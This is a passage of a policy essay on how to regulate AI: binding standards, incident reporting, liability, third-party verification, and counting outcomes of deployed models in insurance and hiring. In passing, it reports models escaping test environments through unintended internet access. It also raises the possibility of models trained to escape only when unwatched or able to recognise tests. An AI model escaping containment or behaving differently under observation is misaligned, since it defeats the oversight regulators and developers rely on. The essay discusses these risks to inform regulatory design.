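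Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other groups wrote to Senate leaders in September, asking the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits (ARI 2026). They argue that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and they cite the summer's incidents as proof that companies cannot write their own rules. But they do not specify what the standards should measure, and the difficulty of deciding that is the main reason for using management rules.

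Firm standards for developers' conduct may be part of the answer, because that conduct is easier to observe than a model's. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. A regulator could require the same of every developer and check compliance by inspecting the test environments. This would be a technology-based rule in Coglianese and Lazer's terms, and it would have prevented all four incidents that Anthropic described in September, since each depended on an unintended internet connection. However, the rule would quickly become outdated, and it would not cover how a model behaves once customers connect it to the internet.

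#### Incident reports

Incident reporting avoids the need to predict which failures matter. The Canary Institute's commentary supports it partly because misbehaviour is currently easy to see, but warns that this may not last. If every escape from a test environment leads to a federal report, a developer could train its model not to escape or accidentally train it to escape only when nobody is watching, and outsiders would see fewer reports in both cases.

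A reporting system also needs safeguards like those in aviation, where pilots who promptly report a near miss usually escape punishment and a separate agency with subpoena power investigates crashes. The July FRONTIER Act gave the Commerce Department reports but no power to demand documents, according to the commentary. A review board for cyber incidents, created in 2022 without a statute, also lacked that power. It did good work on one major intrusion, but the government dissolved it in January 2025 in the middle of another investigation.

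#### Who pays when a model causes harm

Liability makes developers pay for harm regardless of test results. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when a model takes unintended actions against third parties, which would give them a reason to look for failures that regulators had not thought to test for. Court cases and settlements would also slowly build a record of losses like the one insurers use, and that record might be the most useful result for regulators.

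The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, argues that the other duties depend on liability for severe harm to have consequences. It criticizes the framework for stating this as a single principle without working out a standard that a court could use. Liability is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets. Proving which model caused a loss may also be hard.

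The same critique points out that the quality of testing before release depends on the agency that does it, and suggests that with about five leading developers, a government-run system might be faster and more independent than a private market of assessors. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, takes the opposite view. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he says that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, and calls for competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". That accountability would work well for common failures, but a careless verifier could approve dangerous models for years without a catastrophe occurring, just as UBS's risk model had a clean record for eight years before 2007.

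### Uses where a regulator can count outcomes

These difficulties mostly concern the model itself and its rarest failures. When a company uses the model for one task, the model produces one kind of decision, and the company's existing regulator can often count the results. The July FRONTIER Act would have overridden some state rules for developers but left states free to regulate deployers, the companies that use a model.

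| Use | What someone can count | Who could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Car insurance claims | Denials, payments, delays, decisions that a second reviewer reverses | State insurance regulators |
| Hiring | Share of each group that gets an interview | Employment and civil rights agencies |
| Skilled nursing coverage | Whether coverage ends on the predicted day, and wrong denials | CMS |
| Business loans | Approvals, and later defaults | Bank supervisors |

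Suppose Larkfield uses Fenwick's model to read car insurance claims and recommend which to deny. Wrong denials are probably common enough for a small sample to reveal them. If independent adjusters re-examine 400 randomly chosen denials and find that 52 were wrong, Larkfield's regulator can estimate that about 13 percent of denials are wrong, give or take 3 points. The regulator needs no access to the model, and it doesn't matter whether the model can recognise tests, because the adjusters look at real decisions.

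The regulator could also have the model read the same claim twice, changing only the customer's name from one common among white Americans to one common among Black Americans, which would be impossible with human adjusters. If the model denies 4 percent of 10,000 claims under the first set of names and 5 percent under the second, the regulator has found unequal treatment without estimating anybody's race. The model might detect the test, so the regulator should use real claims and compare the results with Larkfield's actual decisions. The experiment would miss differences in treatment based on a customer's address or the age of their car. To find those, the regulator would again need real outcomes by race, with all the problems of BIFSG.

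An employer that screens job applicants with a general-purpose model knows how many it rejected. New York City already requires this kind of count from some employers, though few have published one. The EU classes hiring, credit scoring, and life and health insurance pricing as high-risk uses. These uses carry duties on data quality, human oversight and accuracy, but lawmakers have postponed those duties until December 2027.

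Two practical problems remain even for these uses. Fenwick may update its model without telling Larkfield, so last spring's error rate may be for an older version, and the regulator would have to repeat the sample after each major change. Larkfield also has to log which decisions the model influenced. Without that information, a regulator can find that too many denials are wrong but cannot tell whether the model caused them. CMS declined to collect it from Medicare plans.
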